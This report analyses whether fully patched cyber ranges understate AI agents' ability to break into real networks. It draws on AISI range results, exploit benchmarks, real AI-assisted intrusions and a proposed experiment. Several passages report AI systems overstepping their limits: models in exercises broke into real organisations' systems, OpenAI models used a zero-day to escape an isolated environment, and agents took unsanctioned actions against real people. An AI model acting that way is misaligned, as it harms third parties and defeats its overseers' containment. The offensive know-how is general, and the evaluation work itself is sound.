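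Holm and Rodhe also trained a model to predict success from details of the machine, the software, the flaw and the exploit. Its accuracy was 98.2%, only slightly better than the 96% or more it would have achieved by always predicting failure. But it scored 0.73 out of 1 on F1, a stricter measure that penalises both missed successes and false alarms. Success therefore depended largely on features that similar machines share, so an exploit that fails on one office PC will probably fail on an identical PC beside it.

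The calculation leaves out a real attacker's option to try another flaw if one exploit fails everywhere. If five exploits each had a 10% chance of working everywhere and otherwise worked nowhere, at least one would work 41% of the time, provided that the same control didn't block them all.

More attempts also carry more risk of discovery. In Picus' simulations, 14% of attacks set off an alert, according to Underhill. If alerts were independent, an attacker who tried five machines would have a 53% chance of setting off at least one, and an attacker who tried all 45 would almost certainly do so. But alerts also depend on controls that the machines share, so if the company's software doesn't detect an exploit on one machine, it may not detect it on the others.

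## What patch level do the networks used to test AI attackers have?

Published descriptions don't show that the networks used to test AI attackers are usually fully patched. Most of these networks contain weaknesses that their builders added on purpose, in some cases including outdated software. The best defended, Zero Energy, belongs to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before and after release. When an OpenAI model broke into Zero Energy in November 2026, the network was missing every update from September onwards.

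The builders of a test have four main options for the patch state of its targets:

- They can use current software, so that the only ways in are configuration mistakes, weak passwords or flaws that nobody has found yet.
- They can install outdated software on purpose, usually along with other weaknesses.
- They can plant one known CVE in each target.
- They can mix vulnerable and patched machines, as on a real company network.

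In practice these options overlap, and short accounts of a test often leave out Windows versions and patch dates.

### Ranges with a planted way in

The Last Ones is AISI's emulated company network of about 20 machines in four subnets. An agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. It works from Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with attack tools. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The steps include stealing passwords, moving from one machine to another and analysing a program without its source code. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

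This range is easier than a real network in several ways, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The range has an intentional attack path but no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alerts. Neither this assessment nor AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives Windows versions or patch dates, so readers can't tell whether a public exploit would work on any of the machines.

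The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes outside testers trying the model on private ranges whose weaknesses included "outdated software, configuration errors, and reused credentials". Anthropic does not name the testers, but their results resemble AISI's. In both cases Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, and it failed on a range that imitates industrial equipment. If the company network was The Last Ones, some of its machines probably run outdated software. The match isn't certain, because the card gives the time an expert would need as more than 10 hours, while AISI gives it as 20.

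Agents have improved quickly on The Last Ones. AISI recorded the first complete solves in April 2026, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to succeed. The joint assessment added results for two models that anyone can download, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The results below come from runs of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), except perhaps those for GPT-5.5.

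| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete solves |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

AISI's April evaluation also doesn't give a patch level for its other early range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so its failure is weak evidence about industrial equipment. Tokenfeed, a minor news site, reports that a later version solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. It also reports that this version solved The Last Ones in six of ten, which matches a figure in the joint assessment and makes the report somewhat more credible.

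A range modelled on the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit bureau, is a clearer example of a test network with a known CVE. According to the security vendor Zeron, an AI model exploited a publicised CVE there using only standard open-source tools. It also says that newer models, tested on ranges of 25 to 50 machines, recognised public CVEs instantly and wrote the exploit code themselves. An agent that can do this doesn't need to find a public exploit, so cutting off its internet access would not protect a machine with a well-known old flaw.

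Other planted weaknesses have nothing to do with patches. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes a simulated company network that one AI agent defended against another. The defender changed the network's passwords and blocked thousands of attempts to guess them, but it left the factory passwords on its own monitoring tools. The attacker guessed those, found the new passwords in the logs and took control of the Windows domain, the group of machines and accounts that the company manages together.

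### Zero Energy

Test builders have reasons to make networks harder to attack than the average company's. AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would no longer be difficult enough to tell the strongest models apart. OpenAI also needs hardened targets because its highest risk rating for hacking ability, "Critical", depends on what a model can do against them. A hardened range can therefore test a model's limits well even if it doesn't represent real networks.

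*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) described plans to build ranges with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools. But when AISI later compared downloadable models with the best closed ones, its ranges still had no active defenders or defensive tools.

Zero Energy took five months to build and was a large step up. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its designers identified likely attacks in advance and planned defences against them (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). It has separate Windows directories for corporate, management and research systems. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive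 tasks, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automated software protects the machines.

The agent starts on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no login. Its goal is to recover the stored hash of the main administrator's password in the research domain, which would effectively give it control of the Windows systems there. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that nobody planted a route to this goal.

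| Model | Solves | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking. The two Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened services and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 attempts about 5% of the time, so the result is evidence of a high success rate but doesn't show that the rate is 100%.

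### How far behind Zero Energy's patches were

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November 2026. Zero Energy's machines had a patch baseline from before September. Microsoft had released monthly updates on 8 September and 13 October, and it released November's almost 1,100 fixes on the day the tests began. Zero Energy was therefore at least two monthly updates behind, and at least three from the first evening. Of the four states described at the start, its Windows machines were in the "supported but behind on patches" state.

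The September release fixed two Windows flaws that attackers were already using. Any machine on the range with those flaws would still have had them 63 days later. At the organisations in Qualys' latest data, 21% to 35% of instances of known exploited flaws were still unfixed after that long. So Zero Energy was probably behind a typical company network in fixing recent flaws, but probably ahead on older ones. Real networks keep some machines that are years out of date, and AISI built this one without any.

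A missing patch helps an attacker only if the attacker can find or write an exploit for the flaw it fixes. The agents in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) had no internet access, so they could use only exploits that they remembered, found on their own machine or wrote themselves. Public exploit code for flaws fixed in September was probably too recent for a model to remember, and the agents could not download Microsoft's corrected files to compare them with the old ones.

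However, a model that searches for unknown flaws may find one that the vendor has already fixed. An attack using that flaw would work on Zero Energy but fail on a network with the November update. AISI rightly lists the old baseline as a caveat, though there is no sign that the models' success depended on it.

The lack of internet access was a change for AISI, which in July 2026 still let agents use the open internet to download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs that month took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and AISI then promised tighter controls. The change affects comparisons between ranges because an agent with internet access can look up public exploits for old flaws it finds.

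Two other features of Zero Energy made the attack easier. AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored login secrets, because it worked badly on machines emulated inside other emulated machines. Other ranges of this type may have the same problem. A mistake in the settings of the range's router also let the models reach protected internal services and domain controllers without first breaking into the outer machines.

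The router mistake limits what the test can show about patches, because it makes no difference whether the outer machines are up to date if an agent can bypass them. The result is good evidence about what the Astra models can do from a foothold inside a network, but weak evidence about whether they could get in from outside. Thesis9 reports that AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version.

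Zero Energy was harder to attack than a real network in other respects. It had no real users to make mistakes, no cloud services and fewer machines than most companies have, so it offered fewer ways in. But the attack was easier in that nobody was watching the alerts and no person or AI system responded.

### Tests built from known flaws

Many tests of AI attackers give the model a single program with a known flaw, rather than a network, and measure how far it gets. The program is unpatched by design, so these tests are the opposite of tests on a fully patched network.

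ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws found since 2023 in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The benchmark gives partial credit, and Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which an exploit runs the attacker's own code. The most capable models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra has since achieved a perfect score.

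CyberGym is larger and easier. It contains 1,507 confirmed flaws from 188 open-source projects, and in the version that Anthropic reports, the model gets a description of each flaw and has to trigger it. Mythos Preview triggered 83% of them, and Opus 4.6 triggered 67%. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had 84.5% and Claude Mythos 5 had 83.8%, according to the security company TrendAI. TrendAI's own system scored about 12 points higher than Sol and produced 30% of its proofs without using a language model, so a good deal of the work on known flaws evidently doesn't need AI.

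CVE-Bench also consists of known flaws, all in web applications. A high score on any of these benchmarks shows that a model can exploit a flaw once someone has pointed it out. On a company network, the agent must first find a machine that still has the flaw, and the five conditions for a successful exploit still apply.

AI companies rely heavily on such tests. Anthropic lists ExploitBench and a test on an old version of Firefox among its cyber evaluations for Claude Mythos 5.1. The model did much better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations for which Anthropic reported results. Better results on tests like these don't necessarily show how the models would do on networks with different patch levels.

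### Real systems with known and unknown flaws

Some testers avoid planting anything. FrontierCyber, from the testing company Irregular, gives models real software and hardware with a security objective. Depending on the challenge, the model may have to find a new flaw or exploit a known one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
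|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones, so the labels are evidently a poor guide to what is difficult for a model. These totals also combine known and new flaws. If Irregular published separate rates, readers could see how much more often a model succeeds when a known flaw is available, although the challenges would still differ in other ways.

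The consultancy Booz Allen had 18 models attack what it calls "a real network" (*The Offensive Frontier*, 2026). The attack had seven stages, from gathering information to control of the Windows domain. According to Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026), only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) then closed the gap for the other models. The description "real" leaves the network's patch level unclear, because real networks range from excellent to badly neglected.

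A network that mixes vulnerable and patched machines in known proportions would most closely resemble a company's network. The Swedish range where Holm and Rodhe tested public exploits comes close, but their attacker was a script, not an AI agent.

The table shows how differently the main tests treat patches.

| Test | Patch state | Is a known flaw enough? | Active defenders | Newest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
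| The Last Ones | Not in AISI's evaluations; probably some outdated software | Perhaps for some steps | None | 7 of 10 runs |
| Cooling Tower | Not in AISI's April evaluation | Unclear | None | 3 of 10 runs, according to Tokenfeed |
| Zero Energy | Updates from before September 2026 | Nobody planted one | Automated protection only | 12 of 12 runs |
| ExploitBench | Unpatched on purpose | Yes | None; a single program | 100% |
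| CyberGym | Unpatched on purpose | Yes | None; single programs | about 97% |

### The same agent on outdated and patched systems

None of these tests ran the same agent on the same network at two patch levels. The closest comparison is in the system card for Mythos Preview. Outside testers found that the model was "highly capable" of using known flaws or configuration mistakes to escape from a sandbox, a sealed environment for running programs safely. In a harder test, it found no new exploits in a correctly configured sandbox with "modern patches".

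This is weak evidence that patches make a large difference. The second sandbox was properly configured as well as patched, so the failure might have nothing to do with patches. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts either test involved. The tests also concern sandboxes, so they don't show how much a few outdated machines would help an attacker in an otherwise patched network.

The result is also out of date as a measure of what the best models can do. The testers used an early snapshot of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Later in the year, GPT-6 Astra found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself, Gooding reports. Mythos Preview also found zero-days in other software, according to the same system card, so its failure in one sandbox does not extend to patched software in general.

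Another Anthropic test imitates partial patching more closely. The researchers gave several models 50 groups of crashes from Firefox 147 and asked them to turn a crash into a working exploit. Mozilla fixed the flaws behind these crashes in the next version. Each model made 250 attempts. Almost every success by Mythos Preview relied on the same two flaws, so the researchers removed the crashes those flaws caused and repeated the test.

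Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, and it used four different flaws across the two tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two best flaws. After reading a few of its attempts, the researchers suspected that it had identified those two flaws as promising but could not exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once they were gone.

So removing the most useful flaws does not always lower an agent's score. The test imitates patching imperfectly, because the researchers removed only the examples that pointed to the two flaws and left the flaws themselves in the browser. It also used only Firefox's JavaScript component, without the browser's other protections. But it kept the agent, the software and the instructions the same, so it is a cleaner comparison than the one between two sandboxes.

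GPT-5.6 Sol may provide another comparison. It failed every attempt on Zero Energy, the strong network, though AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped. It may also be one of the US models that solved The Last Ones, the weak network, in six or seven of ten attempts, but the text of the joint assessment doesn't name those models. Even if it is, patches would be only one of several possible explanations for the difference, because the ranges also differ in their protections, their layout and whether the builders planted a route.

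Comparing scores from different ranges is also misleading because the number of available routes can differ. Suppose an agent has to complete 32 steps in order, with a 98% chance of success at each. It would finish 0.98³², or about 52%, of its runs. If a patch cut its chance at one step to 10%, it would finish only about 5%. But if the network offered a second way past that step, with an independent 90% chance of success, the agent would still finish about 49%. A patch that sharply lowers the score on a range with a single planted route could therefore barely change it on a network with several.

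The harness and the token limit also have to stay the same. In Booz Allen's test, a cheap harness mattered more than the choice of model, and Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached 100 million tokens. If one team tested an agent on outdated machines and another tested it on patched ones, a different harness or token limit could explain the difference in their scores.

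Ten runs per network, the usual number on The Last Ones, are also too few to detect a moderate effect. Suppose an agent solved a range in six of ten runs with outdated machines and in three of ten after an update. If the update made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in more than a third of such experiments. A gap at least as wide as the one between Kimi K3's single solve and the best model's seven would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

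## Do fully patched test networks understate what AI agents can do?

A fully patched test network probably understates how often a moderately capable AI agent would get into real organisations. The effect is likely small for the strongest agents, and a lack of defenders on the test network, which makes attacks easier, can outweigh it. Accounts of AI agents on live networks also describe weak or stolen passwords and open services more often than missing patches.

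The case that patched ranges understate agents has four steps:

1. Real networks contain old flaws for which anyone can get an exploit.
2. AI agents can find those flaws and exploit them.
3. A fully patched range has none of those flaws.
4. An agent's score on the range is therefore lower than its success rate against real networks.

There is good evidence that company networks contain unpatched flaws. In Qualys' latest data, about 9% of the instances of flaws known to be exploited were still unpatched after a year, and roughly 13% to 16% of company PCs received no fixes in July 2026. Most public exploits fail on most machines, but an intruder may need only one that works.

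The second step holds in tests such as the range modelled on the Equifax breach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited the publicised flaw there, according to a passage from Anthropic quoted in botwerks' *claude's getting better at evil* (2026). That model is now more than a year old. But the builders had put the flaw on a small range, so it was easier to find than one old flaw among thousands of machines.

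The third step is true by definition but applies to few of the ranges in use. Even Zero Energy, the best defended of them, was at least two monthly updates behind when GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it.

The fourth step needs two more assumptions. The first is that old flaws let the agent succeed in attacks that would otherwise fail, rather than just giving it another way into networks it would have entered anyway. The second is that nothing else about the test network raises the agent's score by as much as the patches lower it.

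### ARTEMIS on a university network

The best evidence on the first assumption comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which compared AI agents with ten professional testers on the live computer science network of a large research university. The network had about 8,000 machines, most of which ran Unix-type systems and only a few Windows. It was fairly well kept, since the university requires monthly vulnerability scans, deadlines based on severity and strict patching.

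The researchers built their own harness, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model hands tasks to other agents working in parallel. They scored each valid finding for difficulty and severity. ARTEMIS with a mix of models came second overall, behind one of the ten professionals.

The study lists every finding, so we can check how many involved old software. The table counts a weakness once for each agent that found it. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and CyAgent is a harness from earlier research.

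| Agent | Valid findings | Findings about outdated or vulnerable software |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 0 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 3 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 1 |

At most 6 of the 27 findings concerned old software, and one or two of those may have been faulty settings instead. The rest were mainly default passwords, shared folders and directories that anyone could read, and settings that exposed information.

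The agents also seem not to have exploited any of the six. Under the scoring rules, participants get full credit for a flaw's difficulty if they exploit it, but lose points if they only confirm it is there. ARTEMIS with several models scored 41.2 for complexity, which is exactly the total for exploiting seven of its nine findings and only confirming the two about old software. The same calculation gives the scores of the two CyAgent versions if they, too, only confirmed the old software.

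The human testers made more use of outdated software than the agents did. Nine of one tester's 13 findings were outdated software with known flaws. Lin and colleagues write that participants got in by exploiting outdated Dell server-management software, among other routes. So old flaws remained on a network with strict patching, and skilled people exploited some of them, but the agents of 2025 did not. If the university had removed all its old software before the study, the agents would have exploited about as much as they did.

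A current agent such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which repairs its own tools and writes new ones, might well have turned some of those confirmed flaws into working attacks. A network with few Windows machines is also a poor test of how agents would do against the old Windows PCs in an ordinary company.

Old software and weak passwords can occur on the same machine. One ageing Dell management controller on the network had encryption so outdated that modern browsers would not load its login page. The human testers gave up, but ARTEMIS connected without a browser and exploited a default password, the same weakness that people had found on a newer controller. A range builder who replaces such a machine with a new, patched one may remove the default password along with the old flaws. The agent could then score lower because the password is gone, regardless of how well it can exploit old software.

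### The FortiGate campaign

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate devices, firewalls that often also let staff connect from home, in over 55 countries. The attacker found management pages open to the internet and logged in to accounts that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that Amazon's investigators saw no exploitation of FortiGate flaws. The report is unusually detailed because the attacker had left attack plans, notes and victims' data on a public server.

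The attacker turned to known flaws only after getting inside. The notes mention several, including CVE-2023-27532, the Veeam backup flaw that Qualys' customers were slow to fix. The attacker largely failed with anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. According to the notes, services were patched, the necessary ports were closed, and some flaws did not apply to the target's version of the operating system. By early 2026 the Veeam flaw had been public for at least two years, so most organisations would have fixed it.

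This is the clearest case here of patches stopping an AI-assisted attack, but the attacker could not compile exploits or work out why one had failed, so a more capable agent might have succeeded on some of the same machines. AWS also doesn't give the number of attempts, so there is no success rate to compare with a score on a cyber range.

When the attacker in the campaign met a well-defended network, they also had the option of moving on to an easier one, and did so. Patching therefore protected that organisation without ending the campaign. An agent on a range has only one network to attack, so its score depends on that one. An agent that could get into only 5% of networks would score badly on most ranges, but would still have 600 victims after trying 12,000.

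### Intrusions that attackers ran with Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude looked for flaws, wrote attack code and tested it, mostly with standard open-source tools. It then collected passwords and certificates and tried them on other systems.

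Anthropic's report names no CVEs and does not describe how well the victims had patched their systems, so readers can't tell whether old software helped the attackers or whether patching protected the other 25 or so targets. The security blog mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic shared no hard technical data that would let others investigate, and the complaint is fair on this question.

A later report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the attacks as familiar ones, involving stolen credentials, unpatched edge devices, exposed services, errors in web applications and phishing. Old software was therefore one of the routes, and some criminals raced to use new patches before victims had installed them. But the individual cases show how much attackers could do without it:

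- Most intrusions by a loose group of criminals linked to the name ShinyHunters began with compromised credentials. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys.
- A French-speaking activist got inside at least 14 of 42 political and media targets. The activist's main technique used a WordPress flaw that nobody had documented, and it worked on at least four websites.
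- A Chinese-speaking group had AI agents search the software of network appliances around the clock. One such search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

Patching would not have stopped the break-ins that used stolen passwords, and victims had no patch for flaws that only the attacker knew about. A fully patched test network can still test an agent's ability to break in either way. It leaves out the unpatched edge devices, but Anthropic doesn't give the share of break-ins that used them.

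Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so the report probably includes too few routine attacks with old exploits. None of these intrusions involved the company's strongest models. Attackers with those models might rely more on new flaws, or exploit old ones in far more places because each attempt would take little effort.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

Some of the most detailed records of AI agents attacking real organisations come from accidents. Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them.

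| Model | How it got into real systems |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Weaknesses in the web application of a company that shared a name with the fictional target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A malicious software package, then credentials that leaked when a security company's scanner installed it |
| An internal research model | Credentials on an exposed debugging page, a database error in a web application, access tokens and passwords |
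| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A machine it could reach, which held a file containing a password |

Neither of Anthropic's accounts mentions a known flaw with a missing patch. The first, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. The September assessment kept that account of how the models got in but revised the explanation of why they carried on. It found biased reasoning and recklessness, where the July account had emphasised a false belief that the targets were simulated. Errors in a company's own web application usually have no CVE or vendor patch, so installing every available update would probably not have prevented these break-ins.

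The incidents are weak evidence of how often each route would work. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it compromised one company's application, but that doesn't mean the others resisted an attack. The tasks also pushed the models towards whatever they happened to find near a missing or unreachable target.

Another accident shows that a strong agent may not need an old flaw. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a zero-day, a flaw that had no patch, to leave an isolated test environment, and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

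### What makes test networks easier than real ones

Several common features of ranges raise the score, which casts doubt on the second assumption, that nothing else about a range raises it by as much as the patches lower it.

Many ranges have a guaranteed way in because their builders planted a chain of weaknesses, so an agent that keeps trying can be sure there is something to find. A real network may contain no route that the same agent could follow. Zero Energy is an exception among ranges, since nobody planted a route there.

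Ranges also contain few distractions. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that language models using a toolkit called Incalmo completed attacks on nine of ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Lin and colleagues ran Incalmo with GPT-5 on the university's 8,000 machines, but it stalled while still surveying the network and found nothing. They blame its rigid plan of tasks. Anthropic had warned that some of Incalmo's tools were made for the research scenarios. Incalmo's success on small ranges did not carry over to the university's network, though this was a test of only one toolkit on one live network.

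The researchers also tested why ARTEMIS had missed four weaknesses that people found. It found three with the strongest hints, but only one when told just which machine to examine. ARTEMIS could therefore carry out attacks that it had failed to notice. An agent on a range with 20 machines has much less to overlook. Known flaws may be easier to notice than odd settings, since scanners look for them by name, so an agent would not necessarily miss them as often in a large network.

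The choice of harness made a much larger difference on the live university network than on a standard benchmark. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of Cybench, a set of short hacking exercises, with the ARTEMIS harness and 45.9% with CyAgent. On the university network, it scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. Changing the exercises' patch level would not have revealed this larger difference, which came from planning and persistence across thousands of machines.

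Defenders probably make the largest difference. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on ranges that did not respond to them, and 0% to 55% of the time when AI agents defended the same kinds of networks. In a military scenario with about 15 machines, a defender using Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker off all of them. In a company scenario, the attack took three times as long and reached 45% fewer machines. Every successful move from one machine to another relied on credentials, so patching the inner machines better might have changed little on these ranges.

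Defenders in these tests may have an easier job than real ones. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which describes contests between AI agents, defenders patched successfully in 54.3% of cases and attackers gained access in 28.3%. That advantage disappeared when defenders had to meet operational constraints. Real security teams always work under such constraints, because they can't shut down a payroll server whenever it looks suspicious.

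Some real organisations also have little active defence. When Anthropic first reported its incidents, it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A range without defenders may be realistic for organisations like these.

### How large the understatement could be

Whether old flaws or missing defenders matter more depends on numbers that nobody has measured, but a simple formula shows how they combine. Let q be the share of organisations where at least one public exploit works, a the agent's success rate in those organisations, and b its success rate in the rest. Its overall success rate is:

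S = qa + (1 − q)b

With invented values of 60% for q, 50% for a and 20% for b, the overall rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 38%. A fully patched range that otherwise resembled these organisations would give a score of 20%, which is 18 percentage points too low.

The result depends heavily on q. Vonahi reported the flaw behind EternalBlue in 4.5% of its 2025 tests. Using 4.5% for q would make S only 21%, but that q is too low because it counts a single flaw. Rapid7's testers exploited at least one vulnerability in 96% of their internal tests in 2018, which would make S 49%. That q is probably too high, because it may count flaws that have no public exploit.

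The understatement also shrinks as agents improve. One way to model the rise from 20% to 50% is to treat the public exploit as a second, independent chance of 37.5%, since 1 − 0.8 × 0.625 = 50%. The same second chance would raise a 90% success rate to about 94%. With q at 60%, that agent's overall rate would be about 92%, so the patched range would understate it by only about two points.

A patched range is therefore most misleading for agents that often fail on it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy every time, so old flaws could hardly have raised its success rate there, though they might have saved it some time. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but that result does not show whether it would have succeeded on a network with a few neglected machines.

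Real networks have defenders and the range does not, which can reverse the gap and make attacks succeed less often on real networks than on the range. The next table reuses the first set of invented numbers and adds the assumption that defenders stop a fixed share of the attacks that would otherwise succeed on real networks.

| Share of attacks that defenders stop | Success on real networks | Score on the patched range |
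|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 20% |
| 25% | 29% | 20% |
| 47% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 11% | 20% |

If defenders stop more than about 47% of these attacks, the patched range overstates what the agent would achieve. The range results above suggest that good AI defenders could stop that many, but no comparable figure exists for ordinary companies. In Picus' simulations, only 14% of attacks set off an alert, though the many actions in a long intrusion give defenders several chances to notice it.

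Defenders might also stop some routes more often than others. Security software may recognise a well-known exploit, while a login with a stolen password can look like normal work. If defenders stopped 80% of the extra successes from public exploits and none of the other successes, the real rate would be 20% + 0.2 × 18%, or about 24%. A fully patched test network would still understate the real rate, but only by about four points.

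### Whether a range should resemble an average network

A range builder could reply that a test should measure skill, and that other data can show how many organisations have a given weakness. This argument has considerable merit. Testers need a network that stays the same to compare two models fairly, while real patch levels change every month. A test of whether a model can beat a hardened target would also be meaningless if the target contained a flaw from 2017.

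But under the formula, this division of labour also requires an estimate of a. Data on real networks can supply q, the share of organisations with an exploitable old flaw, but not a, which depends on the agent. A fully patched range measures only b. Benchmarks such as CyberGym come closer to measuring a, though they leave out the search for a vulnerable machine.

Testers who want to estimate the danger to ordinary organisations need at least two versions of the same network, one patched and one unpatched. They can then weight the results by how common each kind of network is. Testers who only want to know whether a model can defeat strong defences can use the patched version alone, as long as nobody later quotes its score as the chance of a break-in at a typical company.

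### An experiment that could decide it

The most direct experiment would be to rebuild one network at several patch levels and run the same agents on each version, with and without defenders. Passwords, settings, layout, harness and token limit would stay the same. The agents would have no internet access, but every version would include the same offline collection of public exploits.

The patch levels could come from measured survival curves. Windows updates are cumulative, so a machine that lacks a fix from four weeks ago has usually not updated since then. The share of machines lacking a fix of a given age is therefore roughly the share whose last update is older than that. Applying Qualys' latest curve to a network of 20 Windows machines gives this mix:

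| Time since last update | Machines |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 weeks | 13 |
| 4 weeks to 3 months | 3 |
| 3 to 6 months | 1 |
| 6 to 12 months | 1 |
| More than a year | 2 |

This is only an approximation because Qualys' curve has limits, and it probably makes the network look somewhat worse than the average Qualys customer's. A builder could use slower curves for servers and network equipment.

Four versions of the test network would cover the main possibilities: every machine up to date, the mix above scattered at random, the same mix with the old machines together in one department, and every machine a year behind. In the two mixed versions, the builders would randomly reselect the old machines before each run, so that the result would not depend on one lucky placement. Running each version with and without defenders gives eight conditions.

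About 40 runs per condition would usually be enough to detect a rise in success from 20% to 50%. Detecting a rise from 20% to 38% would take about 100. At Zero Energy's median of $168 per solve for GPT-6.2 Astra, 320 runs would cost around $54,000 in model use, though failed runs might cost more, and staff and construction would add a good deal. The experiment should also include weaker models, because a model that always succeeds on the patched version can't do better on the others.

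The testers should also record whether the agent got in each time through a known flaw, a new one, a password or a faulty setting. If agents enter through the same passwords on every version, missing patches matter little, whatever the total scores. If they switch to old exploits whenever these are available and succeed more often as a result, the argument's fourth step holds for those agents on that network.

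The most informative comparison would be between the patched version without defenders, which is closest to the range that the argument criticises, and the mixed versions with defenders, which are closer to a real company. If the agent did better on the mixed versions, the patched range would have understated the agent's abilities even after allowing for defence. The builders would then need to repeat the experiment on a second network with different passwords and settings, because one very easy password on the first could let the agent succeed whether or not the machines were patched.
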